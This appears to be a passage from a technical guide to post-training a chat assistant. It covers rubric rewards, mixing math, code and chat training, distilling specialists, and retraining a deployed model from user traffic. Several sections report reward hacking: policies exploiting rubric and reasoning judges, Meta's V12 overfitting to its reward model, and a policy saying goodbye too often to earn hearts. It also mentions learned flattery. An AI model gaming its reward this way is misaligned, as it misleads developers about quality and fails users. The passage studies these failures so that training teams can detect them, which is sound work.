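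A checklist has an advantage over a single overall score because each question is narrow and a person can inspect the verdicts. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge with a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test of reward models, yet trained better policies. When a model writes the rubric, giving it a reference answer can also help. In Gunjal and colleagues (2026), policies trained on rubrics written with a reference answer scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, compared with 32.0 for those trained on rubrics written without one.

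The objections to rubrics are serious. According to Gupta and Joshi, rubric judges mostly err by accepting. Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on medical rubrics with a weak judge and tracked the criteria that it newly passed. The share of those passes that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training, so the policy was increasingly learning to look as if it met the criteria. Training with a strong judge showed no such trend, but other judges comparing whole responses without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's responses met the listed criteria but got worse in ways the rubric didn't cover, which a better judge can't fix.

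Judges that reason before they decide have a different weakness. Liu and colleagues (2026) found that policies trained against judges that don't reason learned to exploit them, whatever the judge's size. Policies trained against reasoning judges scored well even with the stronger judge used for evaluation, but partly by fooling it too. One reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative writing benchmark this way. A team that trains and evaluates with similar judges could mistake such a score for a large improvement.

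These results support using rubrics for requests where a knowledgeable person could list most of what a good answer contains, as in the mortgage question. Rubrics are a poor fit for the condolence letter, where almost any list would miss what matters. In either case, the team should regularly show people pairs of responses from the trained and starting models, without the rubric, and ask which they prefer.

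For the assistant, a reasonable first assignment is:

| Type of request | Source of reward | Main thing to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Math with a single final answer | Answer checker, with a model reviewing rejected answers if many are correct | Correct answers in unexpected forms |
| Math where the user wants to learn the method | Answer checker, plus a judge for the explanation | Right answers with faulty working |
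| Code that can run | Hidden tests in a sandbox | Programs that pass without solving the task |
| Explanations or reviews of code | Preference pairs or a reward model | Fluent explanations that are wrong |
| Instructions with checkable constraints | A program for the constraints, and a judge for the rest | Replies that meet the constraints but read badly |
| Advice and long factual answers | Rubric based on a reference answer, with a strong judge | Qualities missing from the rubric |
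| Letters, creative writing and casual conversation | Preference pairs or a reward model | Length and flattery |
| Unsafe requests | Preference pairs of a refusal and a response that complies | Refusals of harmless requests |

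## Combining the domains in one model

Math, code and chat need different rewards, but these rewards all update the same parameters, so training that makes the assistant's chat replies warmer can also make it worse at math.

Lanchantin and colleagues measured this effect with online DPO. They trained the same starting model on math alone, on chat alone, on one domain after the other in both orders, and on both domains in the same batches. GPT-4o judged the responses on the two chat benchmarks.

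| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Math only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then math | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Math, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both mixed in each batch | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on chat damaged math, but training on math did not harm chat. Chat training alone lowered Math500 by 12.4 points. Chat training after math training erased the 11.3-point math gain and left the model well below its starting score. When math training came second, the model recovered its math losses and finished 4 points below the math-only run. Training on both domains together scored only 1.4 points below the math-only run on math, which is about the standard error, and slightly above the chat-only run on chat.

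The asymmetry probably comes from the rewards. The reward model scores only replies to chat prompts, so the policy can get worse at math without losing any reward. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute the chat gains from math training to the chat benchmarks containing some math and code prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because math training raised the starting model's AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.2 points but the chat-trained model's by 9.1.

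These runs suggest that two-stage training works better with chat first and math second. The size of the chat gains is less certain because the chat-only run used 1,000 chat prompts, while the chat stage that followed math used 100,000. The score of 78.8 may therefore be due more to the extra prompts than to the earlier math training. The chat scores also look inflated. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is far better at math, scores only 43.5 on AlpacaEval 2, below every 8-billion-parameter model trained on chat. Some of the improvement probably reflects judge models' preferences.

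Each row also reports a single run of one small model with one reward model, and none of the runs included code. A larger model might lose less. Lanchantin and colleagues didn't try keeping some math problems in the later chat stage, which would be an easy way to limit the loss.

### A comparison of four arrangements

A team can train a model on the domains one after another or mix them in one run. It can also train a separate specialist for each domain, then average the specialists' weights or train a single model to imitate them all. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on Qwen3-30B-A3B, starting every run from the same SFT checkpoint.

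Their domains were competition math, instructions with checkable constraints, and software engineering. They first used GRPO to train a specialist in each domain, then measured how much of the specialist's improvement each combined model kept:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{combined model's score} - \text{starting score}}{\text{specialist's score} - \text{starting score}}$$

On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the starting model scored 35.8 and the specialist scored 51.2. The mixed run scored 48.8, so it kept 13.0 points of the specialist's 15.4-point gain, or 84%.

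| Arrangement | Math | Instructions | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One domain after another | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| All domains in one run | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Specialists, plain average of weights | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| Specialists, weights combined by task arithmetic | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| Specialists, SFT on their responses | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Specialists, distillation on the student's own responses | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

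Distillation came first, but its lead over the mixed run is small in benchmark points. The two differ by about 0.2 points on math, 1.1 on instructions and 1.6 on SWE-bench Verified (8 of 500 tasks). Ma and colleagues, several of them at Xiaomi, were testing their own method, and they ran the software and instruction benchmarks only once per model. More importantly for a chat team, every domain in this comparison has an automatic check, so the comparison leaves out the conflict between a reward model and a checker that lowered math scores so much in the 8-billion-parameter runs.

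### One stage after another

Olmo 3 applies SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in sequence, but each stage covers several domains. In the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, DPO lowered the code score by 1.2 points and reinforcement learning lowered the chat score by 2.4, while both stages produced much larger gains in other domains. General chat made up about 29% of the prompts in the reinforcement learning stage, which may be why the chat score fell so little. Tülu 3's last stage had only math and instruction prompts, and the 8-billion-parameter model lost 1.7 points on safety.

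NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a stricter sequence. It starts with reinforcement learning from human preferences, then gives each domain its own stage with automatic checks. Separate stages let the team choose a learning rate and length limit for each domain, and quick math checks never wait for slow test suites. After this training, the 14-billion-parameter model beat DeepSeek-R1-0528, which had supplied its SFT data, on three versions of LiveCodeBench.

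*Nemotron-Cascade* also reports that later stages rarely lowered scores from earlier ones, and that the preference stage improved reasoning. Its stage order matches the better of the two that Lanchantin and colleagues tried, but they found that preference training lowered math scores by 12.4 points. The two projects used different models, prompts and reward models, any of which could explain the disagreement.

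Ma and colleagues had less success training in sequence, first on instructions, then math, then software engineering. Math accuracy fell during the software stage, but the instruction skills survived both later stages, so the skill trained first doesn't always suffer most. They tried only this order, so it's unclear whether another would have protected math.

Regressions do seem to become a problem as the list of domains grows, judging by the successor to NVIDIA's model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) keeps the sequence but adds distillation along the way. For each domain, the developers use the checkpoint that performed best in it to teach the current model what it has lost.

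### Averaging the specialists' weights

Weight merging needs no further training. If θ<sub>0</sub> is the starting model's parameters and θ<sub>k</sub> those of specialist *k*, task arithmetic adds up the changes each specialist made and multiplies the total by a coefficient λ:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_k (\theta_k - \theta_0)$$

Suppose one parameter is 0.50 in the starting model, 0.56 in the math specialist, 0.48 in the chat specialist and 0.50 in the code specialist. The changes add up to 0.04. Averaging the three specialists adds a third of that sum (λ = 1/3) and gives about 0.513. The merged model gets only a third of the change from math training, and a third of the change from chat training partly offsets it. Adding the full sum (λ = 1) gives 0.54, which is closer to the math specialist but further from the chat specialist.

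This dilution may explain why plain averaging kept only 33% of the gains in the comparison by Ma and colleagues, while task arithmetic kept 86%. A merge takes minutes, so a team that already has specialists can try several values of λ. But results can be uneven across domains, as the same merge that kept all of the instruction gains lost more than a quarter of the math gains.

Published results for merging vary widely. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) merges specialists that handle both images and text, and the merge closes 67% of the gap between the base model and the specialists before any distillation. The paper also cites a study in which merging recovered most of the gains and well-tuned offline distillation matched on-policy distillation.

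*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this variation to how far the specialists have moved from the starting model. Most public studies train specialists with a short period of reinforcement learning in one domain, which changes them little. Liang and colleagues, most of them at the video company Kuaishou, instead used six specialists, each trained with large-scale SFT and then reinforcement learning. Merging the specialists kept 24% to 42% of their gains, depending on the formula, and SFT on their responses kept 11%.

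They also moved the weights gradually from the starting model towards each specialist. For business understanding, most of the gain appeared early, so an average of all the models captured 74% of the total gain. Scores on general reasoning and multi-step tool use improved little, or fell, until the weights were close to the specialist's. An average stops well short of that point, and left both scores below the starting model's.

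### Distilling specialists into one model

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses itself and each specialist judges those in its own domain. Ma and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Train one general SFT model.
2. Make a copy for each domain and train it with whatever reward suits that domain.
3. Take the SFT model as the student and have it answer a mix of prompts from all domains.
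4. Send each response to the specialist for its domain, which calculates how likely it would have been to write each token.
5. Update the student so that its probabilities move towards the specialist's, and return to step 3.

The signal for each token *y<sub>t</sub>* is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{specialist}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

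Suppose the student is working out the price of the coat with two discounts and starts to add the percentages. It gave the word "add" a probability of 0.5, while the math specialist gives it 0.05. The signal for that word is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, so the update makes "add" less likely. If the specialist gives a later word 0.6 where the student gave 0.2, the signal is +1.1. GRPO would have given every token in the solution the same advantage, whereas the specialist's probabilities show which step went wrong.

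The signal also has the same unit in every domain, a difference in log-probability, so the team never has to weigh a passed test against a reward model's score in this stage.

Xiaomi used the method for MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2025, the student started at 89.3, the math specialist reached 93.9 and the final model reached 94.1. On the instruction benchmark IFBench, the corresponding scores were 55.4, 68.9 and 66.7. The final model matched or beat the specialist on five of seven benchmarks. These results show that distillation works at this scale, but Ma and colleagues did not run the other arrangements on MiMo-V2-Flash, so the comparison with them still comes from the 30-billion-parameter model.

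The main attraction may be organisational, because each domain team can choose its own settings and restart a failed run without disturbing the others. Ma and colleagues also report that distillation needed far fewer samples than the mixed run, about 25,000 for instructions compared with at least 150,000. That count excludes the 150,000 to 175,000 responses each specialist had used before distillation began.

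**The choice of teacher.** Ma and colleagues replaced their math specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at math. The student's AIME 2026 score fell from 54.5 before distillation to 51.6, whereas learning from its own specialist had raised it to 65.3. With a version of the loss that compares the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed and the score fell below 1%. At the start, the larger model's probabilities were about five times as far from the student's as the specialist's were, so it rated much of what the student wrote as unlikely and gave little guidance on how to improve it. A team can use responses from a strong public model in DPO pairs, but the same model may not work as a teacher here.

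A specialist with the right origin can also drift too far. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, a basic version of distillation kept only 30% of the gains, and tool use fell below the starting model. They made four main changes:

- They started the student from an average of the starting model and all six specialists, which brought its predictions closer to every teacher's.
- They selected prompts that the specialist answered well and the starting model did not.
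- They gave each specialist equal weight in the loss.
- They used a frozen copy of the merged model as an extra teacher on prompts the starting model could already answer, to prevent forgetting.

These and some smaller changes raised the share kept to 91%. Removing the extra teacher lowered it to 61%, and starting from the original model instead of the merged one lowered it to 71%. Random prompts made the training loss fall faster but lowered the share to 77%, probably because the student and specialists already agreed on most of them. A falling loss is therefore poor evidence that the student is gaining skills.

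These percentages make small differences look large. The six specialists scored on average only 3.6 points higher than the starting model, so a one-point difference on the benchmarks changes the share of gains kept by 28 percentage points. Many of the benchmarks are also internal to the company. In a test with public data and a 4-billion-parameter model, the full method kept 97.5% of the gains and the best earlier method kept 94.1%.

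**How much of the teacher's prediction to use.** The formula above uses only the token the student wrote. Ma and colleagues found that this did as well as comparing 64 tokens, while Liang and colleagues lost 19 percentage points when they used only the written token. Both results would make sense if comparing more tokens matters more when the student and teacher differ more. A team with lightly trained specialists can start with the single-token version, which takes less compute.

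Distillation may put a ceiling on a student's performance, because the student only learns to imitate its teachers. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) tested this on four kinds of generated reasoning problem. Distillation quickly approached the specialists' average of 44.7 and then levelled off, while a mixed run improved more slowly but reached 47.7. The paper's own method keeps the checker's reward and strengthens the part of each update that points in the direction the specialist had moved. It reached 58.8. The experiment was small and used deliberately weak teachers, which makes a ceiling easier to hit.

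There are two ways around the ceiling. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), training for MiMo-V2-Flash can combine the specialists' signal with ordinary rewards. Ma and colleagues instead repeated the cycle on Qwen3-30B-A3B, training new math and instruction specialists from the distilled model. After the second cycle, the distilled model achieved an average of 99% of the original specialists' gains, up from 94%.

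A chat specialist may also have learned from its reward model to flatter users or pad its replies. If so, the student will learn to do the same, and no reward in the distillation stage will correct it. The team should read the specialist's replies before using it as a teacher.

### Balancing a mixed run

A mixed run needs no specialists. Each batch contains prompts from every domain, and each response gets the reward for its own domain. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, mixed training kept 88% of the specialists' gains, with no domain below 84%. On the same measure, the mixed run by Lanchantin and colleagues kept 88% of the math gain and slightly exceeded the chat gain. However, several details of the training code can change how much each domain counts, often without anyone noticing.

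**Rewards on different scales.** Suppose a GRPO batch contains one math problem and two chat prompts, with four responses to each. A checker scores each math solution 1 or 0, and a reward model scores the chat replies on an unbounded scale. The replies to one chat prompt differ a lot in quality, while the replies to the other are almost equally good.

| Prompt | Rewards | Minus the group's average | Then divided by the group's standard deviation | Or divided by a fixed number for the domain |
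|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +1.88, −0.63, −0.63, −0.63 |
| Chat, replies differ | 9, 5, 4, 2 | +4, 0, −1, −3 | +1.57, 0, −0.39, −1.18 | +1.60, 0, −0.40, −1.20 |
| Chat, replies almost equal | 5.2, 5.1, 5.1, 5.0 | +0.1, 0, 0, −0.1 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | +0.04, 0, 0, −0.04 |

If the team only subtracts the average, the absolute advantages add up to 1.5 for the math problem and 8 for the first chat prompt. Chat then has more than five times the influence because the reward model uses larger numbers. Dividing by each group's standard deviation brings the totals to 3.5 and 3.1. But it also turns a difference of 0.1 in the last row, which may be noise in the reward model, into an advantage almost as large as those for real differences in quality.

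The last column divides by 0.4 for math and 2.5 for chat, which gives the two domains similar influence and keeps the differences between nearly tied responses small. A team can estimate these divisors before training by scoring responses to a few hundred prompts and taking the typical standard deviation of the scores in each domain. The team should recheck them during the run, since the spread of scores can change as the policy improves.

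Giving every reward the same range does not solve the problem. Olmo 3's math and chat rewards both lie between 0 and 1. But if a judge scores four chat replies 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, their absolute advantages add up to only 0.2, compared with 1.5 for the math problem. Chat would then have too little influence instead of too much.

DPO avoids the issue because it uses only the order of two responses, not their scores. The mixed run by Lanchantin and colleagues used online DPO, so its good result does not show that GRPO would handle the same mixture equally well without rescaling.

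Averaging the loss over all the tokens in a batch gives more weight to domains with longer responses. Suppose the batch follows the assistant's traffic, with 60% chat, 25% code and 15% math, and typical responses have 400, 1,500 and 3,000 tokens respectively. Chat then supplies only 23% of the tokens, code 35% and math 42%, so chat has the least influence even though users need it most.

*Open-MOPD* (2026) identifies the same effect in distillation, where a domain's influence depends on its number of tokens, not its number of prompts. Liang and colleagues found that averaging over all tokens lowered the share of gains kept from 91% to 61%. Tool-use performance fell below the starting model's, even though the long tool-use responses had the most influence.

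They averaged the loss over the tokens in each response, then over the responses in each domain, then over domains. This worked well for distillation, but it may not suit reinforcement learning. Lanchantin and colleagues found GRPO less stable when they divided each response's loss by its length. A mixed GRPO run could instead divide by one typical length per domain, which would balance the domains without changing the relative weight of long and short responses within each one.

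**Sampling ratios.** A domain's share of the prompts in a batch also differs from its share of the useful prompts, meaning those that teach the policy something. Lanchantin and colleagues used 100,000 math problems and 50,000 chat prompts because training skipped about half of the math problems, leaving the two domains roughly even. If the assistant's batches followed its traffic of 60% chat, 25% code and 15% math, and half of the code and math prompts gave no signal, the useful prompts would be 75% chat, 16% code and 9% math. To make the useful prompts match the traffic, the team would have to sample about 43% chat, 36% code and 21% math.

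Each domain's share of traffic is only a starting point for setting the target mix. If the assistant already handles most users' math well, extra math prompts are less useful than math's share of traffic suggests.

Even a good initial balance between domains shifts during training. As the policy solves more of its math problems, more groups consist entirely of correct solutions and stop contributing to the update. Chat groups keep contributing because a reward model can nearly always rank one reply above another. Over a long run, chat therefore takes up more of each update, possibly after its reward has stopped tracking what users want. Setting a quota of useful prompts for each domain and adding harder math problems as the pass rate climbs would slow this drift.

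A team can also repair one lagging domain at the end. Liang and colleagues found that general reasoning was still at 96.9% of its specialist's score after the main run, and that more of the same training barely helped. They averaged the model with the reasoning specialist and trained for 10 more updates, which raised the figure to 99.6%. Scores in two other domains fell by about a point each, despite measures to protect them.

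Lanchantin and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best average of math reward and length-adjusted chat reward. But an average can hide a large loss in one domain, and it depends on the scale of each reward. It is safer to set a minimum score for each domain and choose among the checkpoints that meet every minimum.

### What recent open-weight models use

Several developers of large open-weight models have moved to distilling specialists. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3, MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models trained this way. DeepSeek's change is the clearest because V4's training largely follows that of V3.2, except that distillation from more than ten specialists replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). For tasks without a simple check, the specialists learn from rubrics, and the model itself is trained to act as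 the judge.

DeepSeek says that distillation avoids the loss of performance often seen with weight merging and mixed reinforcement learning. This remains a developer's claim, because its account of the new stage gives no scores for a version of V4 that kept the old one. DeepSeek also says that comparing only the written token often makes training unstable, so it compares all possible tokens instead. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained with only the written token, and Ma and colleagues had no trouble with that method either, so it does not always cause instability.

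The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) similarly claims that merging weights or running SFT on the domains in sequence often improves performance in one domain but worsens it in another. Ma and colleagues' results support this for plain averaging, but task arithmetic came within three percentage points of the mixed run on average.

The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning in general, agentic and coding domains at several levels of reasoning effort. Third-party research notes, also titled *Kimi K3*, describe nine specialists, one for each combination of domain and effort. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) is the most relevant to a chat team because it describes twelve specialists, including separate ones for human preference, safety and declining to answer when appropriate.

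| Model | Specialists | How the developers combine the domains |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten | Distillation using the full list of possible tokens |
| Kimi K3 | Nine | Distillation |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Math, code, instructions, software engineering and tool use | Distillation, with ordinary rewards as an option |
| Solar Open 2 | Twelve, including human preference and safety | Distillation using the full list of possible tokens |
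| Motif 3 | Seven | Distillation using the written token, with no checker rewards |
| KAT-Coder-V2.5 | Five, mostly for coding and tool use | Distillation |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | The best checkpoint so far in each domain | One domain after another, with distillation to recover losses |
| Olmo 3 | None | SFT and DPO, then one mixed reinforcement learning stage |

The popularity of distillation is weaker evidence for a small team, because the developers using it have many domains, including long tool-use tasks, and often a separate group working on each. The assistant has three domains and one team. The results favour DPO on pairs from every domain, followed by one mixed run that keeps a substantial share of chat prompts. If a separate math or code run from the same checkpoint then scores much higher in its domain than the mixed model, the team already has its first specialist and can try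 merging or distilling it.

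## Retraining a model already in use

After release, the assistant's weights stay fixed, but its users change and find new tasks for it. The preference pairs and the reward model still reflect the responses of earlier models. In a retraining cycle, developers collect new data from the deployed model, then train, test and release a successor. The process resembles semi-online training spread over weeks, except that real users supply new prompts each time.

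### What goes stale

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) estimated how much training on outdated prompts worsens a model's responses. They split about a year of English WildChat conversations into twelve periods, then fine-tuned some models on the earlier periods only and others on data that ran up to the test period. GPT-4o rated the up-to-date model's response better in 44% of comparisons and the response of the model trained on earlier data better in 37%. Most of the rest were ties.

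The average loss rate in the paper's abstract is much higher, at 73%, because it includes tests in which a model trained on one user group or region faced prompts from another. The mismatched models lost about 88% of those comparisons. The tests over time were milder by design, since both models' training data covered the earlier periods. Even so, the prompts had shifted slightly more over time than between user groups, so the amount of drift doesn't show how much quality a model has lost. Opening the assistant to customers in a new country may be a better reason to retrain it than another six months with the same customers.

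A model's typical errors change, and some appear only in real traffic. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta retrained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, producing 15 versions in about a year. Users who wrote in Hindi sometimes got replies in English, partly because the reward model favoured English. Meta added these failures to its SFT and DPO data and collected new preference pairs to correct the reward model. On a set of difficult cases, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%.

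The reward model became outdated quickly. Meta collected preference labels in batches and tested each version of the reward model on every batch, including those collected after that version was trained. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the reward model agreed with the annotators. Guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model's data runs to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
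|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| 18 October 2024 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| 18 November 2024 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| 29 December 2024 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September model scored 72.5% on its own batch but only 56% to 58% on the next three, with almost all of the drop coming within a month. This looks more like a difference between batches, each of which has its own prompts and response-writing models, than gradual decay. On a separate set of labels from live conversations between annotators and the model, the September model fell from 60.8% to about 50%, no better than guessing. Adding each new batch to the training data restored accuracy without harming performance on earlier batches.

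*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a partial remedy that reuses old labels. As the policy moves away from the SFT model, the method periodically retrains the reward model, giving more weight to the old responses that the policy is now more likely to write. A response that the policy is three times as likely to write as the SFT model is would count roughly three times as much. The method cannot help with responses unlike any in the old data, such as Hindi conversations if the annotators had seen only English ones.

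### One cycle at Meta

Each new version of Meta's character model went through the same steps:

1. **Sample recent traffic.** Filters remove private and unsafe conversations, and clustering removes near-duplicates. At least 10% of the sample must be opening messages, and no single character may supply more than 3%.
2. **Label it.** Annotators compare pairs of responses, flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor responses. Some chat with the model directly.
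3. **Update the reward models.** Meta trains them on all the preference data so far, including the new batch.
4. **Build new SFT data.** Candidate models, including an unreleased one with 405 billion parameters, write several responses to recent prompts. The reward model picks the best and keeps it if the score is high enough.
5. **Train the successor.** SFT on Llama 3.1 70B comes first, then a small DPO stage for urgent safety and style fixes, and finally online reinforcement learning.
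6. **Test it.** The team runs benchmarks and compares the new model with the previous one. It then runs a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each arm.

Meta measured success in the A/B tests by engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the share of periods in the test week in which a user engaged at all, averaged over users. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. If the periods were days, a user who chatted on two of the seven days would contribute about 0.29 to breadth, however long the chats were.

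The table shows the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch in July 2024. The last two columns give the percentage of prompts on which the reward model preferred the new version's response to the previous version's.

| Version | Release | Breadth | Depth | Reward-model win rate, user traffic | Reward-model win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 19 August 2024 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2 | 49.7 |
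| V9 | 11 September | +1.73% | +1.4% | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| V10 | 30 September | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7 | 65.8 |
| V11 | 25 October | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5 | 63.7 |
| V12 | 25 November | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7 | 43.7 |
| V13 | 5 January 2025 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8 | 57.3 |
| V14 | 14 February | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1 | 57.3 |
| V15 | 25 March | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7 | 50.3 |

Six of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth in Nie and colleagues' detailed results, although they write that seven did. Of the other two, V8 lost breadth and V12 lost depth, so each measure improved in seven versions. Four of the six that improved both (V10, V11, V13 and V14) had confidence intervals that excluded zero on both measures.

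The gains didn't come from retraining alone. V9 introduced images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% in its A/B test, about the same as V9's whole gain. V10 began offering images unprompted, which Nie and colleagues call the main source of engagement in that version. A week is also too short to tell whether people liked a new version or were only curious about it.

In another A/B test, Meta trained the same checkpoint on prompts from either the latest model's traffic or earlier versions' traffic. The recent prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Each prompt is the whole conversation so far, including the model's earlier replies, so using old prompts trains the policy to continue conversations that a different model began.

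In the other test, GRPO gave 1.52% more breadth than online DPO when both started from the same checkpoint and used the same data. Using recent prompts therefore improved breadth about as much as changing the loss did. Nie and colleagues don't report how changing the loss affected depth, and they say several other design choices can matter more.

Training on a model's own conversations can also strengthen its habits. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the responses before the reward model scored them, so that it could not favour emojis. The policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per response over 120 training steps, because the policy copied the style of earlier turns. If the assistant overuses a phrase, the next round of prompts will contain thousands of examples of it. Meta now removes repeated phrases and broken formatting from its prompts as well as its SFT responses.

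The choice of recent prompts also matters. Meta chose those on which the scores of several responses differed most, since the model sometimes does well and sometimes badly on them. Choosing prompts with the lowest average reward, to find the model's weaknesses, had selected four times too many role-playing and romantic conversations, because the reward model gave long conversations lower scores however good the replies were.

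### The version that beat the reward model and lost with users

V12 had the highest reward-model win rate on user traffic, 70.7%, and was the only version to lose engagement depth. On internal traffic, the reward model scored V12's response higher than the old model's only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues conclude that V12 had overfitted to the user traffic on which they trained the reward model. V12 had moved toward responses that the reward model scored highly but had little basis for scoring.

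Meta then decided that a new version's reward-model win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. Nie and colleagues say that V13 to V15 respected this limit, but they report a rate of 68.1% for V14 on user traffic, and V14 had the largest gain in breadth of any version. V11 also did very well, with a rate of 66.5%. A 65% limit would have stopped V11 and V14, two of the best releases, along with the one failure.

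The gap between the two win rates separates V12 from the others more clearly, at 27 points compared with no more than 11 for any other version. One failure is not enough to show how large a gap is dangerous, but a large disagreement between two reward signals is a good reason to stop and read responses. A second reward model that evaluates both responses together would not have helped much, because on user traffic it gave V12 a win rate of 66.8%, close to the 64.0% it gave the successful V14.

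*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends watching for the same kind of disagreement by tracking the distribution of reward scores and looking for responses with unusually high rewards but weak support from independent checks. For the assistant, the team could train a separate reward model on a second set of preference labels, from different annotators and prompts, and never use that model to train the assistant.

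### Engagement and helpfulness

Engagement doesn't measure whether the assistant was helpful or whether users are better off. If the assistant solves someone's problem in one message, that person may leave and count for less depth than someone who needed six. A lonely person who returns every evening raises both of Meta's measures, whether the conversations help or make the loneliness worse. The A/B tests show that Meta could raise engagement by retraining, but not whether this was good for the people who used the characters.

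Optimising for engagement also came with lower scores in other domains. Llama 3.1 70B scored 68.0 on MATH and 86.0 on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. V7, the last version before the public launch, scored 50.5 and 66.6. By V14, MATH had recovered to 58.7, while MBPP had fallen further to 55.8, 30 points below the original model. Meta had kept Llama's own post-training data in the mix to protect these abilities, but it was not enough for code.

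Nie and colleagues highlight a rise in the IFEval score from 59.2% in V2 to 84.8% in V7, but this was partly a recovery, since the starting model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 87.5%. The characters did become much better at staying in role. The share of responses that violated a character's instructions, as measured by a judge model, fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8.

These losses may be acceptable in a product for talking to fictional characters, but they would not be in the assistant, which gets 40% of its traffic from code and math. Its team can copy much of Meta's cycle but should choose a different goal, such as whether users completed their tasks, and should require every new version to meet the assistant's minimum scores for code and math.

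### Learning from users' reactions

Users of a deployed model produce feedback that no annotator has to write, but very little of it is explicit. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed a chat tool for developers for nine weeks and found a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6% of about 36,000 turns. Users of Meta AI, a general chatbot, put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. At those rates, an assistant that writes 100,000 replies a day would get between 100 and 600 reactions a day, and the people who leave them may not be typical users.

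Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tried to train on the heart reactions that users give to replies. They used a million examples from Meta AI's traffic to build a reward model that predicts whether a reply will receive a heart. The reward model looked reliable at first. Across ten model versions, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta measured in live tests.

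Han and colleagues then added this score to the rewards for helpfulness and safety and tried two weights in a live A/B test.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness reward | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one, so the policy learned to say goodbye more often. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and with the higher weight it sometimes said goodbye several turns in a row while the user was continuing the conversation. Because hearts are so rare, the 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies, while about 2,100 more replies per 100,000 contained "bye".

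The correlation of 0.95 did not reveal this because it was measured on models that Meta had not trained to earn hearts. A signal that predicts users' reactions well may stop doing so once a model is trained on it. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only for replies that also score well on helpfulness.

The CharacterFlywheel team reached a stricter conclusion and stopped short of using such signals directly in reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues found several faults in them:

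- Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even when it leads to a good answer, so a model of thumbs favours long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-up clicks cluster at the end of a conversation, where flattery and thanks are common.
- Some uses, such as romantic role-play, have very different ratios of positive to negative clicks from others. A reward model can therefore score the topic instead of the reply.
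- The user's mood in earlier turns affects the prediction more than it should.

When Meta picks responses for SFT, it uses predictions of whether the user will click thumbs-up and whether they will continue only as extra scores. Nie and colleagues give V12's failure as one reason, which suggests that V12 was trained on user signals more directly, though they don't say so outright.

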